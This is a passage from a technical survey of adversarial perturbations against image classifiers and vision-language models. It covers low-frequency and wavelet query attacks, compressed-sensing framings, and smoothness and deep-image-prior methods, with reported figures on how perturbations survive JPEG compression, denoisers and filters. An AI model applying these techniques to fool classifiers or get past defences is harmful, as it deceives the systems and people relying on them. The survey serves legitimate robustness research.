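Guo and colleagues expected this result because such defences do not usually alter low frequencies. That explanation fits JPEG better than the 3-bit reduction, whose rounding does not depend on frequency. A smooth change pushes neighbouring pixels over a rounding threshold in the same direction. The classifier may respond more to that than to scattered jumps, but the experiment can't show whether it does.

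### Low frequencies, or just fewer directions

Restricting the search to the low-frequency corner of the DCT coefficients removes high frequencies, but it also leaves far fewer coefficients to choose, which could speed up the search by itself. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) separates these two effects by comparing masks that keep the same number of coefficients in different places.

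Four masks kept different parts of the spectrum: the lowest frequencies, the highest, a middle band, or a random selection of rows and columns. Each mask kept n² of the 299² coefficients per colour channel, with n equal to 256, 128, 64 or 32. At n = 128, that is 18.3% of the coefficients. The iterative attack, which carries momentum from step to step, had won the attack contest at the 2017 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The budget was 16/255 for untargeted attacks, with one or ten steps, and 32/255 for targeted attacks, with ten steps. Each test used 1,000 images.

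The low-frequency mask beat the other masks in every setting, so having fewer directions to search does not explain its advantage. It also beat the unrestricted attack against some networks, but the unrestricted attack did better against NASNet, an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Low frequencies gave no advantage when Sharma and colleagues made the perturbation on one ordinary network and tested it on another.

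The results were different for adversarially trained networks, which learn from perturbed images as well as clean ones. When the attacker had full access to such a network, the low-frequency attack outperformed the unrestricted one in the one-step untargeted test and the targeted test, but not in the ten-step untargeted test. The low-frequency attack had an advantage in those two tests because the unrestricted attack was much weaker against adversarially trained networks than against ordinary ones, while low-frequency perturbations were about equally effective against both. Sharma and colleagues suggest that adversarial training reduced the network's vulnerability mainly outside the low frequencies, either because low frequencies are harder to defend or because the training attacks rarely used them.

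They also tested four leading defences from the same contest, each of which processes the image before it reaches the adversarially trained network. One uses a trained denoiser, another resizes and pads the image at random, another shears, shifts, zooms and rotates it, and the last applies a median filter. In this test, unlike in the JPEG experiment, the attacker made the perturbations on the network without its defence, so the search received no feedback from the processing.

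Low-frequency perturbations did far better than unrestricted ones here in every setting. The clearest case is the ten-step untargeted attack, where the unrestricted version was slightly ahead without the defences but far behind with them, so the processing must have removed much more of the unrestricted perturbations. The denoiser, which had won the defence contest, gave no protection against the low-frequency ones. This is good evidence that smooth perturbations survive processing they were not designed for, at least on this network and at this budget. However, none of the four defences was JPEG compression, and "low" at n = 128 includes patterns that go from light to dark in little more than two pixels, much finer than anything in the corner with r = 1/8.

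The advantage disappeared on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel photographs. Against an adversarially trained network that already mislabelled 12.9% of the clean images, an unrestricted attack with a budget of 8/255 succeeded on 54.6% of images. Restricting the perturbation to the lowest 16 by 16 frequency coefficients lowered this to 46.4%, and restricting it to the lowest 4 by 4 lowered it to 26.5%. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the images, which therefore contain only a limited range of frequencies.

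### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency by nature?

Defences such as JPEG compression and blurring make the most sense if adversarial perturbations are high-frequency. Researchers disagree about whether they are, partly because their studies measure different things.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, computed the average spectrum of perturbations from a standard iterative attack. For an ordinarily trained network, the energy was spread evenly over all frequencies, so a larger share of it was at high frequencies than in a photograph. For an adversarially trained network, the perturbations shifted towards low frequencies, and their spectrum resembled that of natural images.

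Yin and colleagues also added single waves of fixed strength to test images and recorded how often the classifier failed. The ordinary network was sensitive to nearly every frequency except the very lowest. If high frequencies are blocked, an attacker can therefore look for errors in lower ones, which is why they argue that JPEG should not stop a worst-case perturbation. They caution that a perturbation's spectrum depends on how the attacker builds it, so no such measurement describes all perturbations.

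In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) argue that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the training data and are not inherently high or low. They took the DCT of the gradients that an attack follows and averaged it over many images. On CIFAR-10, the largest gradients were at high frequencies, and adversarial training shifted them lower. On ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of it, the largest gradients were at low to middle frequencies even without adversarial training.

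The same datasets differed in which frequencies a network needs to recognise objects. When Maiya and colleagues dropped 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training, accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Image size, the explanation Sharma and colleagues had favoured, probably doesn't account for all of this difference, because the pattern was similar when Maiya and colleagues shrank the larger images and trained new networks on them.

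An L-infinity budget can also add high frequencies to a perturbation, because the usual attack uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. If the gradient is a single sine wave, its signs form a square wave, which has 19% of its energy at odd multiples (three, five and so on) of the original frequency. Maiya and colleagues note that their "low-frequency" L-infinity perturbations leak into higher frequencies for this reason, while their L2 perturbations do not. Some of the fine detail in an adversarial perturbation may therefore come from taking signs and not from the network.

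The frequencies that hold most of a perturbation's energy are not necessarily the ones that lower accuracy. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) filtered finished perturbations instead of measuring their spectra. On CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version, CIFAR-100, perturbations still lowered accuracy considerably after losing either their high or their low frequencies. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) used wavelets on three image collections, four networks and two attacks. It found the perturbations mainly in the upper part of the low-frequency range but could not isolate them completely in any set of bands.

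### Transformers and vision-language models

Nearly all the networks in these tests were convolutional, meaning they apply small filters across the image. Many newer systems use vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate them to one another, or vision-language models, which connect images with text. The older figures may not hold for these systems.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, compared convolutional networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They removed the high frequencies from clean and perturbed images, then restored those frequencies band by band. With only low frequencies present, convolutional networks did equally well on clean and perturbed images. As more frequencies were restored, accuracy on the perturbed CIFAR-10 images rose to about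 40% and then fell to zero, so the attack depended on the middle and high frequencies.

On transformers, accuracy was already 10 to 20 percentage points lower for the perturbed images when only low frequencies were present, and the gap widened quickly. Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks on transformers work through low and middle frequencies, as do attacks on adversarially trained convolutional networks. An attack on a transformer might therefore survive JPEG compression or blurring better than one on a convolutional network, even if the attacker did not try to make the perturbation smooth.

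Two comparisons suggest that perturbations for transformers on ImageNet rely less on high frequencies than those for some other networks. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) shows perturbations with mainly high frequencies for ResNet-50 and mainly middle to low ones for two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B. It illustrates the attacks on only one photograph, and its ResNet-50 result fits poorly with the low-to-middle slopes that Maiya and colleagues found for convolutional networks on ImageNet. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), which averaged over images, reports that perturbations for an ordinary ViT-B/16 on ImageNet rely less on high frequencies than those for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but still rely heavily on middle ones.

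*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result for smooth perturbations on CLIP, a vision-language model that classifies an image by matching it with short descriptions. CLIP's slopes were large well into the middle and high frequencies. Attacks restricted to low frequencies needed a budget of about 16/255 to do the damage that high-frequency attacks did with 2/255.

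Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, found almost no difference in attack success between frequency bands. They attacked Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, on 400 multiple-choice questions about images, with a budget of 8/255. Low-frequency attacks succeeded on 79.0% of the questions, high-frequency attacks on 82.25% and unrestricted attacks on 81.25%. The largest gap is 13 questions, which could be due to chance.

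The budgets may explain much of the disagreement. In the CLIP tests, low-frequency attacks were especially weak below 4/255, and a budget of 8/255 may be large enough for attacks in any band to succeed. Qwen3-VL-2B was also easy to disturb, since random noise changed about half of its answers in every band. Repeating the comparison at 1/255 or 2/255 would show whether low frequencies are as efficient on this model as they appear.

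### How visible the smooth patterns are

Sharma and colleagues could see low-frequency perturbations at 16/255 when n was 128 or less, although the pictures remained easy to recognise. They could not see unrestricted perturbations at 16/255 or even at 32/255. The contest had used 16/255 on the assumption that changes within that limit would be hard to see. Sharma and colleagues take their result as evidence against using the L-infinity norm to measure visibility.

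By contrast, Maiya and colleagues report that people cannot see low-frequency perturbations on larger images. But their ImageNet budget was 4/255, a quarter as large, so the two findings are compatible. Guo and colleagues also describe their white-box perturbations as imperceptible, with typical changes of only 2 to 3 grey levels. All these judgements are based on sample pictures, not tests with viewers.

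A smooth perturbation can stay hidden if the network is sensitive enough to low frequencies for a small perturbation budget to work. CLIP was not sensitive enough. Low-frequency attacks on it needed a budget of 16/255, at which Nie and colleagues saw conspicuous wavy patterns across the image.

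## Compressed sensing as a way to find a perturbation

An attacker with query-only access has to estimate the slopes of the margin from the classifier's scores. Testing one pixel value at a time would take about 150,000 queries per estimate on a 224 by 224 image. Restricting the search to low frequencies takes fewer queries, but the attacker has to decide in advance which patterns to keep. Another option is compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing. If only a few of the unknown numbers are large, its methods can find both their positions and their values from far fewer measurements than there are unknowns.

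### Recovering a sparse vector from few measurements

A vector is s-sparse if at most s of its entries are nonzero. A measurement is a weighted sum of the entries, with known weights. When there are fewer measurements than entries, infinitely many vectors usually fit the results, but knowing that the right one is sparse rules out nearly all the others.

Suppose there are eight unknown numbers and only one of them is nonzero. Each measurement adds up all eight after flipping some of their signs:

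| Measurement | Signs of the eight numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | + + + + + + + + | 3 |
| 2 | + + + + − − − − | −3 |
| 3 | + + − − + + − − | 3 |
| 4 | + − + − + − + − | −3 |

The first measurement is the plain sum, so the nonzero number is 3. The second measurement is negative, so the number is among the last four. The third is positive, which narrows it to the fifth or sixth position, and the fourth is negative, so it is in the sixth.

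Other vectors with more nonzero entries also fit the results, such as (0, 0.75, −0.75, 0, 0.75, 1.5, 0, 0.75). Its L2 norm is 2.12, the smallest of any vector that fits, while the true vector has an L2 norm of 3. Choosing the smallest L2 norm therefore gives the wrong answer. The L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values, is 4.5 for this vector and 3 for the true one. No vector that fits can have an L1 norm below 3, because its entries must add up to 3. L1 minimisation gives the true vector here, and computers can do it efficiently even with many unknowns.

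Greedy search is the main alternative. It finds the entry whose signs best match the results, fits a value to it, subtracts its contribution and repeats on what is left. In the example, the sixth entry matches all four results, so the search finishes after one round. *A compressive spectral collocation method for the diffusion equation* (2018) uses a standard version called orthogonal matching pursuit. CoSaMP, a related algorithm, adds several entries at a time, then drops all but the best s.

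These methods need suitable measurements. Let Z be the matrix whose rows hold the signs, each divided by the square root of the number of measurements. Z has the restricted isometry property if, for some δ below 1,

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Zv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for every vector v with at most a given number of nonzero entries, where ‖v‖ is the L2 norm. In words, measuring a sparse vector roughly preserves its length. Two different s-sparse vectors differ by a vector with at most 2s nonzero entries. If Z roughly preserves the length of every such difference, the two vectors cannot give the same results.

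In the example, δ is 0.5 for vectors with two nonzero entries. This is enough to identify any single nonzero number but not two, because a vector with ones in the first and fourth positions gives the same four results as a vector with ones in the second and third.

Random signs work well for large problems. According to *Zeroth-Order Regularized Optimization (ZORO)* (Cai, McKenzie and colleagues, 2020), recovering d unknowns, of which s are nonzero, takes about s · log(d/s) measurements, times a constant that is typically around 1. For 150,528 unknowns with 1,000 nonzero entries, that is roughly 5,000 measurements.

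### A low-frequency search described as compressed sensing

Li, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack*, present the search for a perturbation as a compressed sensing problem. They suppose that some successful perturbation p is sparse in the DCT and has its large coefficients at low frequencies. If Ψ is the DCT and Φ is a matrix that keeps m of the coefficients, the "measurements" of p are

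z = ΦΨp.

Li and colleagues choose Φ to keep only the low frequencies. They rebuild the perturbation by multiplying z by the transposed matrices, p ≈ ΨᵀΦᵀz. The attacker does not know p, so they search for a z that makes the classifier mislabel x + ΨᵀΦᵀz. For ResNet-50, the search covers 1,500 numbers instead of 150,528. It covers 2,000 for VGG-16 and 4,000 for Inception v3, two other ImageNet networks.

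At each step, the attack raises or lowers each number in z by a fixed amount, or leaves it unchanged. It keeps the new z only if the margin loss falls. For each number, it records how often each of the three moves has coincided with a fall, and it chooses later moves with probabilities proportional to these success rates. If raising a number has worked 40% of the time and the other two moves 20% each, the attack raises it with a probability of one half.

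Li and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with an L2 budget of 5, which is a typical change of about 3 grey levels at 224 by 224 pixels. They allowed 2,000 queries per image. The table gives the success rate and the average number of queries over all images, with each failure counted as 2,000:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 52.0%; 1,521 | 60.7%; 1,402 | 26.1%; 1,777 |
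| Bandits with tiling | 74.7%; 970 | 78.6%; 871 | 55.9%; 1,274 |
| SimBA-DCT | 87.0%; 779 | 88.5%; 722 | 61.2%; 1,181 |
| Li and colleagues, moves chosen evenly | 82.9%; 790 | 88.5%; 663 | 62.1%; 1,118 |
| Li and colleagues, full attack | 84.8%; 668 | 90.3%; 548 | 65.3%; 1,051 |

NES estimates the slopes from scores at random nearby points, and the bandit attack adds assumptions about the slopes, described below. The full attack needed 11–24% fewer queries than SimBA-DCT, although SimBA-DCT succeeded slightly more often on ResNet-50. These were strong results in 2020, but all three classifiers predate that year, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

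The attack does not use compressed sensing in the sense of the eight-number example, although it is described that way. The attacker makes up z rather than measuring an existing perturbation, and the queries return only the classifier's scores. An ordinary inverse DCT then turns z into a perturbation, without L1 minimisation or greedy recovery. Nothing in the search keeps z sparse, and each of its numbers initially has a two-in-three chance of changing at every step.

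The claim about restricted isometry also fails. Li and colleagues argue that orthogonal matrices guarantee the property because they preserve a vector's length. The full DCT, which keeps every coefficient, does preserve length, but Φ deletes about 99% of the coefficients. In the example, keeping only the first four of the eight numbers would give four zeros, because the 3 is in sixth position. Likewise, a single high-frequency DCT pattern is as sparse as a perturbation can be, but Φ maps it to zero. Φ preserves a vector's length only if it keeps all of the vector's nonzero coefficients.

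Li and colleagues also derive their matrix simply as a set of low-frequency DCT patterns, and this second derivation is enough to explain the method. Guo and colleagues had used the same kind of restriction to low frequencies in 2018. If the 1,500 numbers are divided equally among the three colour channels, each channel has about 500, close to the number of coefficients in a 22 by 22 corner. Li and colleagues chose 1,500 through trials on 100 images, without using the formula s · log(d/s).

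One of their own experiments suggests that the improvement comes from the low frequencies. Adding the low-frequency matrix to NES raised its success rate on ResNet-50 from 52.0% to 79.2%. Adding a random Gaussian matrix, a textbook choice in compressed sensing, left it at 50.7%. One would expect this without any sparse recovery, because NES can try at most 2,000 random directions within the query limit, so confining it to a random subspace changes little.

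They also ran the basic iterative method with full access to each network. It succeeded on every image with or without the matrix, but the average L2 size on ResNet-50 fell from 4.03 to 2.06 with the matrix. The unrestricted attack probably produced perturbations much larger than necessary, since every perturbation allowed with the matrix was also allowed without it. In Guo and colleagues' white-box test, which minimised the size of the perturbation directly, restricting the frequencies made the perturbation larger.

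### Measuring the slopes with random queries

In ZORO, by contrast, the queries really are measurements. The attacker adds a faint pattern of random signs to the image and records how much the loss changes. If z is the pattern, h its strength and g the list of slopes, then for small h

[f(x + hz) − f(x)] / h ≈ z₁g₁ + z₂g₂ + … + z_d g_d.

This is a sum of the slopes with random signs, like the sums in the example. After enough such queries, CoSaMP looks for a sparse g that fits the results, and the attack moves the image a step along the estimated slopes. A large h lets curvature in the loss distort the result, but dividing by a tiny h magnifies noise in the scores. Cai and colleagues show that the error bound is tightest at h = 2√(σ/H), where σ is a bound on the noise and H is a bound on the curvature.

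In *A Zeroth-Order Block Coordinate Descent Algorithm for Huge-Scale Black-Box Optimization* (2021), Cai, Lou and colleagues moved the search from pixels to wavelet coefficients. They expected the slopes to be sparser there because wavelets capture the important features of an image. A 299 by 299 image has 268,203 pixel values, but their transform produces 676,353 coefficients because it extends the image at its borders. Estimating all the slopes at once would need a lot of memory, so they divided the coefficients at random into about 4,000 blocks of 170 and updated one block at a time.

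For each block, Cai and colleagues make 52 queries and use CoSaMP to find up to 10 nonzero slopes. The random division spreads the important slopes roughly evenly over the blocks. The theory assumes that the remaining slopes are exactly zero, and they leave the approximately sparse case to later work. They do not assume in advance which slopes are nonzero. The attack of Li and colleagues instead assumes that the perturbation itself is sparse and fixes the positions in advance.

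They tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet images with Inception v3 and a limit of 10,000 queries. It succeeded on 92% of them, with an average L2 distortion of 14.1 and 2,131 queries to the first success. ZORO, working on pixels, succeeded on 90%, with a distortion of 21.1 and 2,950 queries. A variant that changed only the photograph's larger wavelet coefficients did best, succeeding on 96% with a distortion of 13.7 and 1,662 queries. These distortions are more than twice the limit of 5 in Li and colleagues' tests, so the success rates are not comparable with theirs.

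At 52 queries per block, 2,131 queries are enough for about 41 blocks. An average attack had therefore changed at most about 400 of the 676,353 wavelet coefficients by its first success, so the perturbation is very sparse in that basis.

Cai and colleagues say that their wavelet attack produces "more natural-seeming" results than sparse pixel attacks because the inverse transform spreads out the energy of each change. A sparse change to pixels leaves isolated specks, while a change to one coefficient of their wavelet, whose filter is 90 values long, covers a wide patch with a faint ripple. The argument is sensible, and they support it with example pictures and the lower L2 distortion. But L2 distortion is a poor predictor of what people notice, and they did not ask viewers to judge the images. Spreading out the energy also does not give a perturbation the statistics of a photograph.

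### How sparse are the slopes?

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, had already considered compressed sensing for query attacks and decided against it. They calculated the slopes of Inception v3's loss for 5,000 ImageNet images and measured how much of the slopes' L2 weight was in the largest coefficients, using pixels, a wavelet basis and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds a few patterns that capture as much of the variation in data as possible. They found that none of these bases made the slopes significantly sparse, but noted that another basis might. They did not test the DCT.

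The full gradients of 5,000 images are much better evidence than the smaller sample from which Cai and colleagues drew a different conclusion in 2020. They took 100 random points, sorted the slopes at each one by size within a random 1,000-dimensional subspace, and saw them fall off quickly. But sorted values can fall off quickly even when they aren't sparse. If you draw 1,000 numbers from a bell curve, for example, the 100 largest in magnitude hold about 44% of the sum of the squares.

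The two papers also differ in what they mean by sparse. Cai and colleagues call the slopes compressible if the i-th largest is at most i^(−1/p) times the gradient's L2 norm, for some p between 0 and 1, so that the sizes fall faster than 1/i. They do not claim that most slopes are zero, but the condition is still strict for an image. If all 150,528 slopes had the same size, each would be 1/388 of the norm, and the condition would fail by the 388th slope.

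The guarantee for CoSaMP is even stricter. Its error bound includes the size of the part of the gradient outside the s largest slopes, plus about ten times the size of that part after measurement. Measuring with random signs typically leaves the size about the same, so the total error can be about 11 times the size of the part left out. For the bound to be smaller than the gradient, the s largest slopes must hold more than about 99% of the sum of the squared slopes.

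Image gradients probably fall far short of that, even in the DCT. By the estimate in the previous section, the lowest-frequency 1.6% of DCT coefficients hold about 40% of the squared slopes of the network that Guo and colleagues attacked. The largest 1.6% must hold at least as much. In static, the largest 1.6% would hold about 12%, so the network's slopes are clearly concentrated, but much too weakly for the guarantee to apply.

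An attack can work without the guarantee because it needs only a direction that lowers the margin. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with the fast method at a budget of 0.05, about 13 grey levels. They gave the attack the correct sign for a random 20% of the slopes and a random sign for the rest. The attack still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images. Cai and colleagues expect their estimate to remain useful when the slopes are neither sparse nor compressible, since it is still likely to point downhill.

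A successful attack is therefore also weak evidence that the slopes are sparse. In the eight-number example, the spread-out solution with the smallest L2 norm was wrong, but its cosine similarity with the true vector was 0.71, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. With random measurements, this similarity is typically the square root of the ratio of measurements to unknowns, or about 0.55 for 52 measurements of a block of 170. The wavelet attack could therefore have found a fairly good direction within each block without assuming any sparsity. Running the attack with the smallest-L2 solution in place of CoSaMP would show how much the sparsity assumption adds.

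Ilyas and colleagues show that NES is nearly equivalent to this smallest-L2 solution, which in their analysis is the best available estimate for an attacker who knows nothing about the slopes. They improved on it by assuming that slopes change little from one step of the attack to the next and that neighbouring pixels have similar slopes. They measured a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between the slopes at successive steps. The similarity between neighbouring pixels lets the attack use a single value for each tile of 6 by 6 pixels.

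With an L-infinity budget and a limit of 10,000 queries, these assumptions cut the failure rate on Inception v3 from 22.2% to 4.6%. On the images that NES could also solve, the average query count fell from 1,735 to 703. Tiling, a crude form of the low-frequency restriction, reduces Inception v3's 268,203 input values to about 7,500. When Li and colleagues replaced the tiles with their DCT patterns in the same bandit attack, its success rate on ResNet-50 rose from 74.7% to 78.3%. Both versions depend on slopes being smooth, which the attacker can assume before making any queries.

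### Recovery and survival

Compressed sensing can rebuild a sparse signal from incomplete data, using a program that is given the measurement matrix and searches for a sparse vector that fits the data. A classifier has no such step and works directly on the compressed image. Compressed sensing therefore doesn't imply that a sparse perturbation will withstand the loss of data in JPEG compression.

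Sparsity can help a perturbation survive JPEG in a more limited way, by concentrating its energy in a few coefficients, as with the checkerboard. This works only if the perturbation is sparse in the patterns JPEG uses. A wavelet that stretches across many blocks may leave only a little energy in each coefficient.

Cai and colleagues tried simple denoising on the images from their wavelet attack that had fooled the model. They transformed each image, set the small coefficients to zero and transformed it back, which is a basic form of the sparse models that defenders use to remove perturbations. They tested three transforms (two kinds of wavelet and the DCT) at four thresholds. Depending on the transform and threshold, denoising undid the attack on 63–79% of the images, or 58–78% for the variant of the attack that changed only large coefficients. Denoising worked best with transforms other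 than the one used in the attack. Cai and colleagues did not test the pixel attacks in the same way, so it is unclear whether the wavelet perturbations were more or less fragile than the pixel ones.

Li and colleagues did not test compression or resizing. Their perturbations are smooth, but the attack stops as soon as the model scores a wrong class highest. Even with a more efficient search, losing a small part of the perturbation could therefore restore the correct label.

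## Image priors: smoothness penalties, the deep image prior and generative models

The low-frequency and wavelet attacks build a perturbation from patterns the attacker picks in advance. An attacker can instead let every pixel vary and add an image prior, a rule or model that favours natural-looking images. The prior may be a short formula that penalises roughness, an untrained network that fits photographs faster than random noise, or a generative model trained on many photographs.

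### Penalising roughness

Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. For a perturbation r in one colour channel it is

TV(r) = Σ |r(i+1, j) − r(i, j)| + Σ |r(i, j+1) − r(i, j)|,

where i and j are a pixel's row and column, and the sums run over all pairs of vertical and horizontal neighbours. To use it, the attacker adds it to the quantity that the attack minimises:

loss(x + r) + λ‖r‖² + μ · TV(r).

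The loss falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label, λ sets the price of size, and μ sets the price of roughness.

A 224 by 224 channel has 99,904 pairs of neighbouring pixels. If every pixel moves up or down by 8 grey levels at random, about half the pairs differ by 16 and the rest by 0, so the total variation, the sum of these differences, is about 800,000. A checkerboard of the same strength has twice that. A smooth wave with three cycles across the picture and the same L2 norm has a total variation of about 30,000, and a uniform brightening has zero.

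Total variation penalises a sharp edge no more than a gradual change of the same size. A row that rises steadily from −8 to +8 contributes 16, and so does a row that jumps from −8 to +8 in one place. With squared differences, the jump would contribute 256 and the steady rise only about 1.1. Squared differences therefore favour gentle slopes, while total variation also allows the flat areas and sudden borders that photographs have.

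*SmoothFool* (Dabouei, 2020) modifies DeepFool by blurring the search direction. In each round, it runs DeepFool to reach the boundary between two classes, computes the gradient there, passes it through a low-pass filter and steps in the filtered direction. According to the abstract, extremely smooth perturbations exist for widely used networks, and smoothness makes perturbations much more robust to defences and more likely to work on other networks.

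Such claims are hard to compare across papers because there is no agreed measure of smoothness. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found none for adversarial perturbations and proposes one based on blurring. The method blurs the perturbation by increasing amounts, records how far each blurred copy is from the unblurred version, and averages these distances with less weight on the strongest blurs. A smaller average means a smoother perturbation.

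These penalties and filters apply the same rule to every part of the picture, but soft blotches and fine noise that stand out against a clear sky can go unnoticed in foliage.

### Smooth where the photograph is smooth

Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth adversarial examples*, let the photograph decide where the perturbation has to be smooth. They give each pair of nearby pixels i and j a weight wᵢⱼ, which is large if the two have similar colours in the photograph and close to zero if they do not. The roughness of the perturbation is then

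Σ wᵢⱼ ‖r̂ᵢ − r̂ⱼ‖²,

where r̂ᵢ is the change at pixel i, divided by the square root of that pixel's total weight. Suppose, ignoring that scaling, that two neighbours in the sky have a weight of 0.9 and two neighbours on either side of a roof edge have a weight of 0.01. If the perturbation differs by 8 grey levels between them, the penalty is 57.6 in the sky and 0.64 at the roof. The perturbation can therefore jump at the photograph's own edges and be noisy in its textures, but must change slowly over flat areas.

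Simply adding this penalty to the loss works slowly. It links only close neighbours, so information needs many iterations to spread across the picture, and every iteration requires a pass through the classifier in both directions. Zhang and colleagues therefore make smoothness a constraint. The attack adjusts an unrestricted list of numbers z, and the perturbation is always a smoothed version of z. The smoothing step finds the r that minimises

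(α/2) Σ wᵢⱼ ‖r̂ᵢ − r̂ⱼ‖² + (1 − α) ‖r − z‖²

and then rescales it. With α at 0 the perturbation is just z, and as α approaches 1 the smoothing becomes very strong. They used 0.997 for ImageNet. The rest is the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack.

They tested the attack on the 1,000 ImageNet images of the 2017 NeurIPS contest, with full access to the networks. On Inception v3, the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack and the smooth version both succeeded on 99% of images, but the smooth version reduced the average L2 distortion from 4.91 to 3.00. At 299 by 299 pixels, this is a change from about 2.4 grey levels per colour value to about 1.5. On a version of ResNet-50, the distortion fell from 9.84 to 5.99, with success rates of 99% for the ordinary attack and 98% for the smooth one.

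Zhang and colleagues' own baselines suggest that smoothing weakens an attack, contrary to their conclusion that it does not. The unrestricted attack could have found any of the smooth perturbations, so it can only have needed larger changes because its search was poor. An iterative attack with an L2 budget and no smoothing did much better than either version, with a distortion of 1.80 on Inception v3 and 3.63 on ResNet-50, and succeeded on every image. When they smoothed the gradients of that attack, the distortion rose to 2.10 and 4.80 and the success rate fell to 96% and 93%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the crude way they added smoothing, which may be right, but the iterative attack without smoothing still found the smallest perturbations on both networks. On an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits, however, the smooth Carlini-Wagner attack did slightly better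 than the best unrestricted attack, with an average distortion of 2.39 compared with 2.52.

Zhang and colleagues measured visibility with a formula, most apparent distortion (MAD), rather than by asking viewers to judge the images. In an earlier comparison of fifteen such formulas, MAD had agreed best with a panel of viewers. The smooth perturbation had a lower MAD score than the ordinary Carlini-Wagner one on 93% of the ImageNet images. Much of this could be due to its smaller size, but the paper also shows examples in which the smooth perturbation has the larger L2 distortion and still the lower MAD score, which is better evidence that its shape helps.

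Zhang and colleagues also built a tool that magnifies faint patterns by subtracting a local average from each pixel and dividing by the local contrast. Ordinary perturbations appear clearly in the magnified image, while the magnified smooth example looks like the magnified original. They point out that a detection program might still find statistical traces.

The arithmetic of JPEG suggests that this kind of perturbation should survive well. In flat areas, where JPEG removes fine noise, the perturbation is smooth, and its noise is in busy areas, where JPEG removes less. Zhang and colleagues did not test JPEG. They tested a weak bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar brightness, so it smooths flat areas and keeps edges. They made the perturbations on Inception v3 without the filter and then put the filter in front of it:

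| Attack | Success with the filter | Average L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 82% | 4.75 |
| Carlini-Wagner, smooth | 68% | 2.91 |
| Iterative, L2 budget | 100% | 5.14 |
| Iterative, L2 budget, smoothed | 95% | 5.13 |

The smooth Carlini-Wagner attack survived less often overall than the ordinary version, but its perturbations were smaller. Counting only perturbations with a distortion of at most 5, it succeeded on 67% of images and the ordinary version on 50%. The smooth and ordinary iterative attacks had almost the same distortion, and smoothing slightly reduced survival. Whether smoothing helps at equal distortion therefore depends on the attack.

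The smooth attacks also did worse against an adversarially trained Inception v3, even with full access to the network. The smooth Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 75% of images and the ordinary one on 95%. Sharma and colleagues had found that low-frequency perturbations were about equally effective against adversarially trained and ordinary networks. Smoothness that follows the photograph does not seem to share that advantage.

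### An untrained network as the prior

Even with random, untrained weights, a convolutional network favours natural images over static. This tendency is called the deep image prior. *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior* (Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse, 2019) uses it to make perturbations.

The original use of the prior was to repair images. A network G with weights θ receives a fixed sheet of random noise N and outputs an image. The program adjusts the weights until the output matches one particular picture x, by minimising

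‖G_θ(N) − x‖².

If x is a noisy photograph, the output resembles the clean photograph before it reproduces the noise, so stopping early removes much of the noise.

Gittings and colleagues attribute this to the network's use of the same small filters across the whole picture. Adjusting one weight therefore changes the output in many places. Photographs repeat similar edges and textures, so an adjustment that improves one patch of grass tends to improve the others. In static, an adjustment that helps at one pixel is as likely to do harm at the next, so the network fits static slowly.

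The network can still produce static eventually. A single layer of 3 by 3 filters between two sets of 128 channels has 147,456 weights, nearly as many as there are numbers in a 224 by 224 colour image, and the network has several such layers. The prior therefore affects which images the network reaches first but does not rule any out.

For the attack, Gittings and colleagues add a second term:

J(G_θ(N), y) + λ‖G_θ(N) − x‖².

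J measures how far the classifier's output is from full confidence in a chosen wrong class y, and λ is 0.00001. The network rebuilds the photograph from noise while the first term pulls the result towards the wrong label. The perturbation is the difference between the final output and the photograph, r = G_θ(N) − x. It includes any fine detail the network failed to rebuild, as well as the changes that fool the classifier.

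They attacked VGG-19 and GoogLeNet on 1,000 ImageNet images and then compressed the results as JPEGs at quality 80. Viewers recruited online compared the results for 100 of the images. They saw the original next to two perturbed versions, one from the deep image prior and one from another attack, and chose the version closer to the original. Five people judged each set. In the table, the last three columns give their verdict on the deep image prior's version relative to the attack in that row:

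| Attack | VGG-19, before and after JPEG | GoogLeNet, before and after JPEG | Prior more visible | No difference | Prior less visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep image prior | 100%, 63% | 93%, 71% | | | |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100%, 7% | 99%, 7% | 78% | 5% | 17% |
| L-BFGS | 100%, 6% | 98%, 7% | 34% | 52% | 14% |
| DeepFool | 98%, 57% | 98%, 45% | 59% | 37% | 4% |
| Iterative, smallest budget that works | 100%, 11% | 75%, 23% | 36% | 50% | 14% |
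| Iterative, budget 0.1 | 100%, 99% | 88%, 86% | 8% | 16% | 76% |

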